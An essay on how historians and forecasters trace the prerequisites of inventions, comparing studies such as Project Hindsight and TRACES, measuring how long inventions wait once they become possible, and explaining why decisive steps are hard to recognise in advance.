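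"Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science" sorted about 340 events by purpose. About 70 percent were non-mission research, which sought knowledge without special regard for its application. About 20 percent were mission-oriented research, which sought information for a particular application before anyone had built a prototype. About 10 percent were development and application, which covered prototypes and engineering design. Non-mission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

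### Why the two studies disagreed

Research for its own sake accounted for less than half of one percent of the events in Hindsight and about 70 percent in the other study. The usual explanation is Hindsight's short time window. Its teams generally traced technology back no further than 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. If basic research takes longer than that to reach a weapon, a study with this window will leave it out, however much it contributed.

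Hindsight's own data support this objection. Directed basic research, which set out to solve an assigned problem, took about nine years to reach a system, but some of the undirected research took 20 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that the results were not a valid measure of the long-term value of undirected research. It also doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing the quantum theory of electrons in solids, which predates the period the study covered.

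We can estimate how much the window matters by applying it to TRACES. About 70 percent of the non-mission events had happened by 20 years before the innovation, and 85 percent by ten years before. For mission-oriented events, the figures were 38 and 62 percent. The table shows what would remain of 100 typical TRACES events if the researchers had ignored everything before the window. We count all development work as recent, which makes the window look like a stronger explanation.

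| Type of event | No cut-off | 20-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mission research | 70 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Mission-oriented research | 20 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Development | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-mission share | 70% | 48% | 37% |

Most of the weapons Hindsight studied went into development in the 1950s or early 1960s, so its real window was usually ten to 20 years. On these figures, the window explains about a third to a half of the disagreement. Even with a ten-year window, the non-mission share would be far above Hindsight's.

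Hindsight's defenders reply that for most systems, the number of events fell steadily as the teams looked back more than about five years before development began, well within the study's window. If early science had been important, they argue, the number should have risen towards the start of the window. The decline is good evidence that most of the engineering behind these upgrades was recent. It is weaker evidence about science, because the non-mission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is mostly outside Hindsight's window. If there were two waves of work, one scientific and one technical, a study with a short window would capture only the second. Files and memories also become scarcer with age, so the teams would have found fewer early events in any case.

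The choice of cases probably matters at least as much. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it left out everything the two had in common. The second Minuteman inherited all the science in the first, so none of that science could count as an event. TRACES started with innovations that had no close predecessor. So Hindsight may be a fair guide to how people improve a mature technology, while TRACES may be a better guide to where a first version comes from.

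But TRACES had only five cases, which were not chosen at random. Two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientific research, so we would expect scientists to have done much of the early work. *Influences on Innovation* (Roberts 1981), a review by a management scholar at MIT, calls the sample biased and self-serving. It also criticizes such studies for drawing conclusions about innovation in general from a few radical breakthroughs, when most innovation is incremental.

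Differences in classification widened the gap further. Hindsight's teams had a detailed list of categories, while each TRACES team used its own judgement about what counted as non-mission. Much of the early work on ferrites, for example, took place at Philips, the Dutch electrical company. An investigator might call a Philips physicist's papers on magnetic crystals non-mission research because of their content. Another might disagree because of the company's reasons for employing him.

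Each study's results suited its sponsor. The Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, found that the department had paid, directly or through its contractors, for about 94 percent of the research its weapons used. The National Science Foundation's study found that innovation rests on the sort of research the foundation funds. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) sides with the department, calling its study objective analysis and the foundation's very unscientific. That seems too kind to Hindsight, whose teams worked for the department or its contractors. Organisations that want credit will also usually be easier to trace. One Hindsight team noted that companies were happy to supply reports of their contributions, whereas government laboratories often lacked the time, the records or the motive to do so.

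### Needs, decisive events and medicine

In 1966, a panel under Morris Tanenbaum, the research director of Western Electric, took a more modest approach. Price (1968), in *Scientific Research and Innovation*, describes the panel's ten case histories of new metals, ceramics and polymers. In nine of them, someone had explicitly recognized an important need, and this was a major factor in bringing researchers and engineers together. The science that solved the problem usually existed already, and the need rarely prompted new science.

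The panel's members each chose a case in which they believed research and engineering had interacted fruitfully, so the panel could not have learned how often that happens. The finding about needs is more robust. Roberts lists eight British and American studies, covering different industries and periods, in which a need prompted 60 to 80 percent of successful innovations. But a need seldom explains when an innovation appeared, since people had wanted to fly for centuries before they could. A need helps explain which of the available ideas someone took up, and perhaps how long that idea had gone unused.

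Price ran the Air Force's office for basic research, so he was not neutral, but he made a good criticism of Hindsight. He argued that most new technology comes directly from earlier technology, so a study that looks for the origin of each technical advance will nearly always find it in earlier technology. Science reaches engineers in ways that are harder to trace, through training, textbooks and conversation. In the Tanenbaum cases, people whose main interest was basic research took part in most of the interactions in only three of the ten histories. But when the panel counted only the interactions that led up to the invention, more than half involved basic research or a basic researcher.

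The National Science Foundation then paid the Battelle research institute in Ohio for a follow-up to TRACES. The study appeared in 1973 and covered cases including the heart pacemaker, hybrid corn and dry photocopying. Unlike the earlier teams, Battelle's researchers picked out the "decisive" events from a long list of significant ones. They believed that without these events the innovation would not have happened or would have come much later. Non-mission research made up about a third of the significant events but only about 15 percent of the decisive ones.

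Battelle's definition is close to the one used here, and the result shows how much depends on weighting. But the researchers used their own judgement to decide what would have been seriously delayed. They did not estimate the delay in years or check systematically whether a rival was about to take the same step. So their 15 percent is better evidence of what experts thought was important than of how replaceable each step was.

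In medicine, the best-known study is by the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, who published their main results in 1976. To avoid hand-picking their cases, they asked specialists to vote for the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. From the ten winners, which included open-heart surgery, they worked back to 529 key scientific articles. About 41 percent of these reported work that had no connection, at the time, with the disease it later helped to treat. For example, heparin stops blood from clotting during heart surgery, but the medical student who found it in 1916 was looking for substances that make blood clot.

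Comroe and Dripps classed about 62 percent of the articles as basic research, but they counted any study that tried to explain a mechanism, even if the author was a doctor trying to cure a patient. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise and judged the method unreliable. They instead used citations to study advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and put the basic share at between 2 and 21 percent. The original 41 percent figure is probably more informative than the 62 percent figure, because it does not depend on what counts as basic. It suggests that someone listing a treatment's prerequisites in advance would have missed many of them, since nobody yet connected them with the disease.

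### Critical technology events

The US Army revived the method four decades after Hindsight began. In *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) defined a critical technology event as an idea, analysis or decision that had a major impact on a weapon's development. They counted 134 events, with 55 for the Abrams tank, 44 for the Apache helicopter and 35 for the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Unlike Hindsight's teams, they included decisions by managers, such as the choice of a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank. They also included some promising work that never went into the weapons.

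About 40 percent of the events came from government laboratories, 28 percent from industry and 20 percent from the two working together. These shares varied widely by technology. Government laboratories produced more than half of the events for the tank, because the Army had long experience with armour and guns and few others had reason to acquire it. Industry produced half of the events for the missiles. For a sponsor predicting who will take the next step, the type of technology seems a better guide than the overall shares.

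Lyons and colleagues traced each weapon's development back only as far as the previous generation. They explained that they could have followed the tank's infrared sights back to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century, but that this would have told the Army little about what made the new tank better than the old one. Their rule is sensible for an agency deciding how to run its laboratories, but poor for estimating how long the tank would have taken to develop from scratch.

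Lyons and colleagues disagreed with Hindsight's conclusion that science mostly helped engineers by explaining what they were already using. They thought basic research had directly supplied a weapon's foundations, usually well before its development began. That is plausible, but their count can't support it because they deliberately left out most of that research.

### Scoring patents by their wording

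Interviews are slow and depend on what people remember. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy, 2021) instead compares the texts of about nine million American patents granted since 1840, on the idea that an important patent should differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones.

They first turned each patent into a list of its words, with a weight for each word. A word counts for more if it appears often in the patent and was rare in earlier patents. When "filament" first turned up in patents for lamps it would have had a high weight, while "device" would have had almost none. They then scored the similarity of each pair of patents, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. For each patent *j* they calculated

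importance of *j* = (total similarity to patents in the next 10 years) / (total similarity to patents in the previous 5 years)

Suppose two patents from the same year both have a total similarity of 120 to later patents. The first has a total similarity of 40 to earlier patents, so it scores 120/40, or 3. The second has a total of 120 to earlier patents because its language was already common, so it scores 1. The number of patents changes over time, so the economists compared each patent with others from the same year and called the top tenth breakthroughs.

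This method works even for periods before 1947, when the patent office began to print citations to earlier patents, and it doesn't rely on a panel of experts who have an interest in protecting their budgets. It also gives high scores to many patents that historians already thought important.

The score cannot serve as an early warning because its numerator depends on later patents. Edison's lamp patent dates from January 1880, so its full score was not available until 1890, when his Pearl Street station had been running for over seven years. A forecaster could use a shorter period, but the score would be less reliable and would still come after other inventors had begun to build on the patent. The denominator is available immediately, but it identifies only unusual patents, and most of those have little influence on later ones.

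A high score does not show that a patent was decisive, either. Two inventors who read about the same discovery may use the same new words without either having influenced the other. The method also misses steps outside the patent system. Sprengel announced his pump in a chemistry journal, so a search of American patents would not find it.

### Invention and use

The British historian David Edgerton has a more basic objection, that all of these studies begin with inventions. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that histories of technology concentrate on when things were new, although most technologies become most important long afterwards, and old ones often matter more than their replacements. For example, the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also took more than 600,000 horses.

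The contraceptive pill, one of the five TRACES cases, raises the same difficulty. It was a good subject for a trace because it was a striking innovation with a long scientific history. The condom is much older and has little such history, but its use grew again in the 1980s because of AIDS. The steps behind the pill therefore explain only part of how people avoided pregnancy and disease in the twentieth century.

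Edgerton thinks we should judge a technology by comparing it with the alternatives available at the time. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways in 1964. He estimated that national income in 1890 would have been only a few percent lower without them, because canals, rivers and wagons could have carried most of the freight. Other economists have disputed the figure, but the reasoning applies to any trace, because a step can be decisive for a technology that was itself replaceable. If locomotives would have come 30 years later without a better boiler, the boiler was decisive for the railway, but by Fogel's estimate the delay would have made little difference to the American economy.

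This objection does not affect the use of traces to date a first version. It matters much more when someone measures a technology's importance by the length of its scientific history.

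## How long inventions wait once they are possible

A good trace gives a date for each prerequisite of an invention. The waiting time is the gap between the last of those dates and the invention itself. For Edison's lamp, it was fourteen years counting from Sprengel's pump, or less than ten counting from good generators.

If inventions usually appear within five years of their last prerequisite, a forecaster can focus entirely on predicting when that prerequisite will arrive. But if they often take a century, she could predict the prerequisite perfectly and still be wrong about the invention by several generations.

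Some waits seem to have been very long. In a 2010 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok used the term "ideas behind their time" for ideas that people could have had much earlier but didn't. One of his examples is the randomised trial, which needs no special equipment, so he can imagine one of Aristotle's students proposing it. The student would have struggled to interpret a small trial without probability theory, which dates from the seventeenth century. Tabarrok suspects that these ideas are harder to discover because people assume that anything so simple and useful would already exist.

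### Which waits need explaining

In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, an essay for his organisation The Roots of Progress, Crawford (2022) counts an invention's wait only from the point when it is technically possible and has a market. Technical possibility can depend on scientific knowledge, components, materials or manufacturing techniques. Having a market means that someone can make the invention at a price that someone else will pay. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, for example, but Crawford thinks it did not catch on because it had no market.

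Even then, someone has to get the idea, find the time and money, and work through the approaches that fail. Crawford expects this to go faster when more people do research, when they communicate quickly and when the market is large, and slower when there are taboos. He therefore thinks that a wait of many years is normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything older. He isn't surprised by the decade or more between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug, or by the half-century between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and treats deployment as a separate matter.

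By Crawford's test, a delay needs explaining if it was much longer than normal for its period and the invention would have had an obvious effect on a major industry, so the cotton gin is a better puzzle than the wheeled suitcase. He says he can't immediately think of any gap that his model fails to explain. One reader fairly objected that the model is hard to falsify, since social context can account for any delay. With so many factors to choose from, a forecaster can use the test to decide which delays to investigate, but not to predict how long the next one will be.

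An inventor who has all the parts must still find an arrangement of them that works. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as a search through every possible combination of parts, materials and natural phenomena. He borrows an estimate based on the 272 named equations that Wikipedia listed, each describing some regularity that a device might use. Each equation can be included or left out, which gives 2²⁷² combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if each new piece of information ruled out half of the remaining combinations, 272 pieces would be enough to single out one. Theory and failed experiments both supply such information, which is a good reason to expect later inventors to search faster.

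### Potter's study of 190 inventions

Earlier in 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure these waits. For each of 190 inventions, he estimated when a well-equipped team with five years to work might first have succeeded (the earliest plausible date) and when the job would have been fairly easy (the straightforward date). Specifying the team avoids some of the difficulty with the aeroplane, where the answer depends on how much the imagined inventors could discover for themselves.

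Potter put these questions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and got usable answers for 166 of the inventions. He published the full prompt and the output for each invention, as Marginal Revolution notes, so readers can check the reasoning.

Sixty-four percent of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 18 percent took more than a century. Ninety percent appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date. Waits were shorter after 1900. Missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science did.

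Tabarrok concludes that people usually invent useful things quite quickly once they can, though this depends on what counts as quick. A 40-year wait is short in a history of technology, but a forecaster who expected the invention within ten years would have been off by at least 30 years.

The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were among the inventions that took longest to appear after they became possible. The French physician René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up paper, which a doctor could have done many centuries earlier. But the sounds of the chest are of little use to a doctor who doesn't know which diseases cause them, and Laennec learned that by comparing what he heard with what he later found in autopsies. If that knowledge counts as a prerequisite, the wait for the stethoscope was much shorter.

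The finding about technology and science also needs careful interpretation, because science often affects an invention through a component or material that arrives later than the science behind it. Technology would then be the last prerequisite even for an invention that depended heavily on science. But the last prerequisite is the one that matters for forecasting, so the finding is a reason to watch materials and components as well as scientific discoveries.

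### The Fleming valve, the turbojet and the maser

In the early 1880s, researchers at Edison's laboratory noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside a lamp from the hot filament to a separate metal plate, but not in the other direction. Whinnery's *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers* gives this discovery, the Edison effect, as an example of practical work that led to new science, since it helped J. J. Thomson discover the electron. The British engineer John Ambrose Fleming experimented with such lamps in the 1880s and 1890s. In 1904, while advising Guglielmo Marconi's radio company, he realised that one of them could detect radio signals by turning a rapidly alternating current into a one-way current. The lamp used this way became known as the Fleming valve, the first practical electronic tube.

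The parts for a radio detector had existed for about twenty years. But nobody needed one in 1884, because Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves deliberately in the late 1880s and Marconi founded his company in 1897. The wait was seven years if we count from the start of commercial radio. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who used the longer one would mistake a lack of demand for slowness by inventors.

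There was demand for the turbojet much earlier. In this engine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where fuel burns. The hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then leaves as a jet. The physics was old, and a French engineer, Maxime Guillaume, patented the arrangement in 1921. But early compressors wasted so much power that the turbine produced little or none beyond what the compressor used, and the turbine blades had to survive great heat while spinning very fast. Frank Whittle filed his British patent in 1930 and ran an engine in April 1937. Hans von Ohain independently ran one in Germany the same year, and his next engine powered an aircraft in 1939.

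Two teams succeeded within months of each other, which suggests that the wait was short. Part of the wait was due to a lack of money. The British Air Ministry declined to support Whittle at first, and he let his patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. Potter's well-equipped team would not have had that problem, so it might have built a turbojet some years sooner with much the same compressors and alloys.

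The maser, which amplifies microwaves, is harder to date. It relies on stimulated emission, in which radiation makes an excited atom or molecule give off more radiation of the same wavelength. Albert Einstein described this process in 1916–17, and experiments confirmed it in the 1920s. Hecht notes in *The Discovery of the Laser* that in 1939 the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using it to amplify light but did not pursue the idea.

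There were two obstacles. Most molecules are normally in their lowest energy state, where they absorb radiation, so an amplifier needs a sample in which most are excited. Even then, one pass through the sample amplifies the radiation only weakly. According to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, the physicist Charles Townes saw how to overcome both while sitting on a park bench in Washington in April 1951. Two Harvard physicists had recently produced a mostly excited sample, and Townes knew from his wartime work on radar that a metal cavity of the right size reflects microwaves back and forth. In such a cavity, the radiation could pass through the sample many times, stimulating more emission each time.

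Charles Townes's group at Columbia University sent a beam of ammonia through an electric field, which pushed the unexcited molecules aside and let the excited ones into a resonant cavity. The device was generating its own microwaves by April 1954. Joseph Weber, a graduate student and former Navy radar engineer, had independently thought of amplifying microwaves by stimulated emission, but he left out the cavity, calculated that the effect would be tiny and gave up.

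Whinnery writes that the maser required microwave sources, detectors and waveguides, all of which came out of wartime radar. On that account, the maser became possible in 1945 and was built about nine years later, in 1954. Lasers do with light what masers do with microwaves, and Whinnery thinks the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some of them, including the fairly simple helium-neon laser. Nobody built a laser until about 1960, roughly a quarter of a century later.

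Radio engineers had always found shorter wavelengths harder to produce, and the laser was delayed partly because most people wrongly assumed that this would continue all the way to visible light. In 1957 Townes wrote down an equation for the proportion of excited molecules he needed and found that, under suitable conditions, it hardly depended on the wavelength. The first laser worked less than three years later. The laser had needed an insight more than a component, and a forecaster in 1935 would have found it very hard to put that insight on a list of missing steps.

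### How reliable are the dates?

The results of Potter's study depend considerably on judgements about when each invention became possible. Using the straightforward date instead of the earliest plausible one raises the share of waits under 50 years by 26 percentage points, or about 43 of the 166 inventions. The 24 missing answers matter less. Counting them all as long waits would lower the 64 percent share to about 56 percent, and counting them all as short waits would raise it to about 69 percent.

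Nobody can rerun history with a well-equipped team, so each date is an estimate. An AI model that has learned from histories of technology may repeat their explanations of why an invention came when it did, which would make waits look too short. It may also miss a prerequisite, which would make them look too long. Crawford was surprised that navies took until the late eighteenth century to adopt a good system of signalling with flags, until he learned that sailors had needed telescopes on board to read the flags.

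In another essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, he argues that anyone who thinks an invention could have come earlier has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay. He had described the forerunner of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient materials, before someone pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings. A model's answers probably could not meet this standard for 166 inventions. The total is still more reliable than any single date, as long as the errors are not mostly in the same direction.

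Crawford also sets a demanding standard for showing that an invention could not have come earlier: a strong motive, several earlier attempts, and an enabling technology that made a large, measurable difference. The electronic computer meets this standard. ENIAC, finished in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, which used electromechanical relays. He is therefore confident that the electronic computer could not have come before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907, which gives a wait of 38 years. But ENIAC had more than 17,000 tubes and may also have needed the more reliable tubes that came later. The starting date is therefore uncertain even in this case, one of the best documented, and the wait may have been shorter.

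### First versions that nobody could use

The end of the wait is uncertain too, because the first working example may be useless. The steam-driven ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century did turn, but Watt's engine produced about 250,000 times as much torque, according to one analysis that Crawford cites. Crawford calls devices like Hero's demonstrations and reserves the word "invention" for a version that solves a practical problem. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* gives the less extreme example of the revolver, which existed in the 1500s, about three centuries before Samuel Colt made it famous.

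Townes's maser was a demonstration in this sense. He had wanted waves shorter than a millimetre for research, but his group calculated that a cavity for them would work badly, so they switched to waves of 1.25 centimetres, for which good generators were already on sale. The first maser produced about a hundredth of a microwatt. Masers were later used as very sensitive amplifiers in radio astronomy, but more convenient devices soon replaced them in most other uses.

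The measured wait depends on whether a study counts the first crude version or a practical one as the invention. A study that stops counting at the first crude version will understate the wait for something useful. It will overstate the wait if it starts counting when a crude version was possible but stops at a practical one, because that period includes the years a necessary improvement took to arrive. A forecaster should therefore use the same definition for the start and end dates, and it should match the target of the forecast.

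### Inventions that nobody has made yet

Potter's list can include only inventions that already exist. If two inventions became possible in 1980 and one took 20 years while the other will take 120, only the first can appear in a list made in 2026. No invention that became possible after 1976 can have a recorded wait of more than 50 years. The list therefore makes waits look shorter than they are, especially for inventions that became possible recently.

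The bias can be large even over a long history. Suppose that waits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* years, and that the number of inventions becoming possible each year grows at a rate *g*. Short waits are then over-represented, because they come from recent years, when more became possible. The waits on the list have a mean of

1 / (1/*m* + *g*)

The table shows what a historian would find if the true mean were 100 years.

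| Yearly growth in new possibilities | Mean wait on the list | Within 50 years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 39% | 37% |
| 1 percent | 50 years | 63% | 14% |
| 2 percent | 33 years | 78% | 5% |

With growth of 1 percent a year, the list looks much like Potter's, although only 39 percent of inventions really arrive within 50 years. The table therefore shows that his results are compatible with much longer waits than they suggest. It doesn't show that his figure is wrong by this much, because nobody knows the actual growth rate and real waits may not follow this distribution.

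The same bias could explain some of the shortening after 1900. A fairer comparison would give every period the same amount of time. For example, one could compare inventions that became possible around 1850 with those that became possible around 1950, keep only those made within 50 years, and see whether the later group still came sooner. It probably would, since far more people now do research and they hear about each other's results much faster, but the size of the change is doubtful.

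### Using waiting times in a forecast

The evidence that long waits occur is stronger than the evidence that they are rare. Missing inventions can only hide long waits, so their absence can't explain why 18 percent of the inventions studied took over a century, though overlooked prerequisites may have inflated that figure. Short waits are clearly common among inventions people were already trying to make, like the turbojet.

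That difference matters because Potter's imagined team already knows what to build. The real wait for a stethoscope or a laser included the time before anyone had the right idea. When a technology already has a name and many people are working towards it, that part of the wait is over, so the average wait for all inventions is probably too long an estimate. The people working on it may still lack an insight about how to build it, as those who wanted shorter microwaves did before 1951.

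Suppose the last prerequisite for a technology arrives in 2030. If Potter's 64 percent within 50 years came from a constant yearly chance, that chance would be about 2 percent, and the technology would have only an 18 percent chance of existing by 2040. If many well-funded teams raised the yearly chance to 10 percent, its chance of existing by 2040 would be 65 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree entirely about the missing step and still disagree about whether to expect the technology in the 2030s.

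## Why decisive steps are hard to recognise in advance

A forecaster who knows which step is missing still has to notice when somebody takes it. Bell Telephone Laboratories announced the transistor in the summer of 1948, and the *New York Times* put the news on an inside page, in a column called "News of Radio". In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg collects many similar cases and calls it a "mistaken conceit" to laugh at them. Most of the people involved made sensible judgements given the evidence they had.

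### First versions perform badly

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) reports that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, a pattern he noticed while studying past breakthroughs for the research group AI Impacts. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took a whole day to send a few hundred characters and failed permanently after three weeks. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

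Korzekwa's explanation is that people trying to reach a milestone improve the one or two properties it depends on and let the others get worse. For example, the people who got a First World War bomber across the ocean gave up its bombs for more range. Theodore Maiman built the first laser using a simple design, while his rivals worked on designs with clearer practical uses but which were much harder to get right.

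The first electronic computers were also impressive and impractical. ENIAC filled a huge room, and if each of its roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes had a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, one would fail about every five and a half hours. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s, and Rosenberg thinks Watson was not necessarily far wrong about machines like ENIAC. But Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

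A new technology also has to compete with an old one that may still be improving. Rosenberg notes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and that new machinery cut their crews by two-thirds. Someone comparing the two kinds of ship in 1860 would have had to guess how fast each would improve.

Korzekwa has not tested his patterns statistically. Most of his cases began as candidates for a study of sudden jumps in performance, which favoured technologies with a clear measure of progress. He estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong. The first atomic bombs, which he gives as an exception, were effective weapons because the material was so scarce and the war so urgent that the designers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

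### Missing complements

A step may be of little use until someone takes another step that complements it. Charles Townes recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the laser, on the grounds that light waves had never been important to communications. That was true, because telephone engineers had no good way to carry light over a distance. Glass fibres existed in the early 1960s, but they lost about a decibel per metre, which left only 1 percent of the light after 20 metres. In 1970 the glass company Corning made a fibre that lost less than 20 decibels per kilometre, which left more than 1 percent after a kilometre. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first optical one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

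Bell's lawyers would have had to foresee optical fibre to value the laser correctly. Rosenberg prefers to call this ignorance, not uncertainty, because nobody had even a rough probability distribution over the laser's uses. His description seems right for the late 1950s but too strong for the 1960s. In 1966 the engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that impurities caused most of the loss in glass and that a purer fibre could carry telephone calls. Someone who had read their paper could have made a reasonable forecast of this use four years before Corning made such a fibre.

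People also tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the one they already have. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between points that no wire could connect, such as a ship and the shore. He did not foresee broadcasting, which needed cheap receivers in people's homes and somebody to make programmes.

### Disagreement, divided knowledge and secrecy

Korzekwa found that in nearly every major advance he looked at closely, experts disagreed about which methods would work until somebody succeeded. The team behind the 1858 telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire. The physicist William Thomson had calculated that the delay grows with the square of the length, so doubling a cable's length would quadruple the delay. Wildman Whitehouse, a former surgeon who was the company's electrician, rejected this and tried to force signals through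 with about 2,000 volts, which probably helped ruin the cable.

An investor in 1857 could not easily have told which of them was right. The disagreement itself would not have been much of a clue, since experts also argue about methods that never work. Experiments usually settle such arguments, so it isn't surprising that the arguments last until the decisive experiment. Korzekwa adds that the experts generally agreed on the outline of the problem and knew which questions were still open. A forecaster can at least learn from such experts what a successful demonstration would have to show.

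Decisive steps are harder still to recognise when no one person has all the relevant knowledge. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist, published his discovery of penicillin in 1929. The mould's product was weak and unstable, and Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for infections on the body's surface. Purifying it required expertise in chemistry. Harold Raistrick's group in London tried in 1932 but lost the active substance while extracting it, and gave up. At the end of the decade, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain assembled a team of medical researchers and biochemists at Oxford. The team succeeded in purifying penicillin, but its apparatus produced too little to save the first patient.

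Korzekwa attributes a ten-year delay in penicillin's development largely to scepticism, misunderstanding and disagreement about its properties. Crawford does not find a gap of that length surprising. Both could be right if ordinary development is slow partly because people with different training need years to correct each other's mistakes.

Sometimes the people who take a step keep it secret. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, formed a committee in 1940 that judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft. It expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year, according to Rosenberg, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Von Ohain's engine had already flown in Germany, but the committee presumably did not know, since both countries kept the work secret.

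A decisive step can stay secret for decades. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Researchers in America published the idea in 1976 and essentially the same method in 1977, but Britain did not disclose its work until 1997. Anyone relying on the published literature in 1975 would have thought nobody had taken the step.

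### Few promising results are decisive

Rosenberg's examples are mostly of people who underestimated a success. He chose them from the most important innovations of the century, so they cannot show how often scepticism is justified. Scepticism is usually justified. Kline and Rosenberg point out in *An Overview of Innovation* that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market.

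Because decisive results are so rare, even a good judge will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 promising results are decisive, and that a judge recognises 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. She flags 4 decisive results and about 50 ordinary ones. The chance that a flagged result is decisive is

(0.005 × 0.8) / (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 7 percent

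These numbers are illustrative, but they may be generous. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) quotes James Fisk, president of Bell Laboratories, who thought that only one or two scientific problems in a thousand would be truly rewarding. The table shows how the answer changes, still assuming that the judge recognises 80 percent of the decisive results.

| Decisive results per 1,000 | Ordinary results wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged results that are decisive |
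|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 54 | 7% |
| 2 | 5% | 52 | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 14 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8 | 50% |

Even if the judge caught all five decisive results, the share in the first row would rise only to about 9 percent. Reducing false alarms, for example by asking a second judge to review the flagged results, would raise it much more. If the second judge were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 56 percent of the results they both flagged would be decisive, although requiring both to agree would miss over a third of the decisive ones. But experts in a field share the same training and read the same papers, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

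An entire field can mistake a discovery for a decisive step. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich discovered a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known, and others soon found ceramics that did so at much higher temperatures. The two physicists won a Nobel Prize the next year, and newspapers predicted lossless power lines and levitating trains. The physics was sound, but the ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, and decades later they had only modest uses.

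Still, a 7 percent chance is about 15 times the original chance, and a forecaster can follow 54 results much more easily than 1,000. A flagged result is therefore worth watching, but it usually does not justify moving a forecast by years.

A judge may also look for a major technical advance when progress comes from something simpler or more gradual. Kline and Rosenberg call the shipping container an innovation of "almost embarrassing technological simplicity", yet it greatly reduced the cost of handling freight. They also point out that electricity generation became far more efficient in the twentieth century without any sudden major change, through small improvements that even specialists often missed. A field like that may have no single decisive step.

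### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome makes a past event seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) measured this effect in three experiments on students in Israel.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average increase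 of 10.8.

The report also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than did students who really didn't know it. In the third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it, even though they had been told that the other students didn't know what had happened.

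Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, reports that a 2021 team repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but that attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. The same team replicated a related 1977 study about the results of scientific experiments, finding an effect of 0.4 standard deviations among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, though its size may vary a lot.

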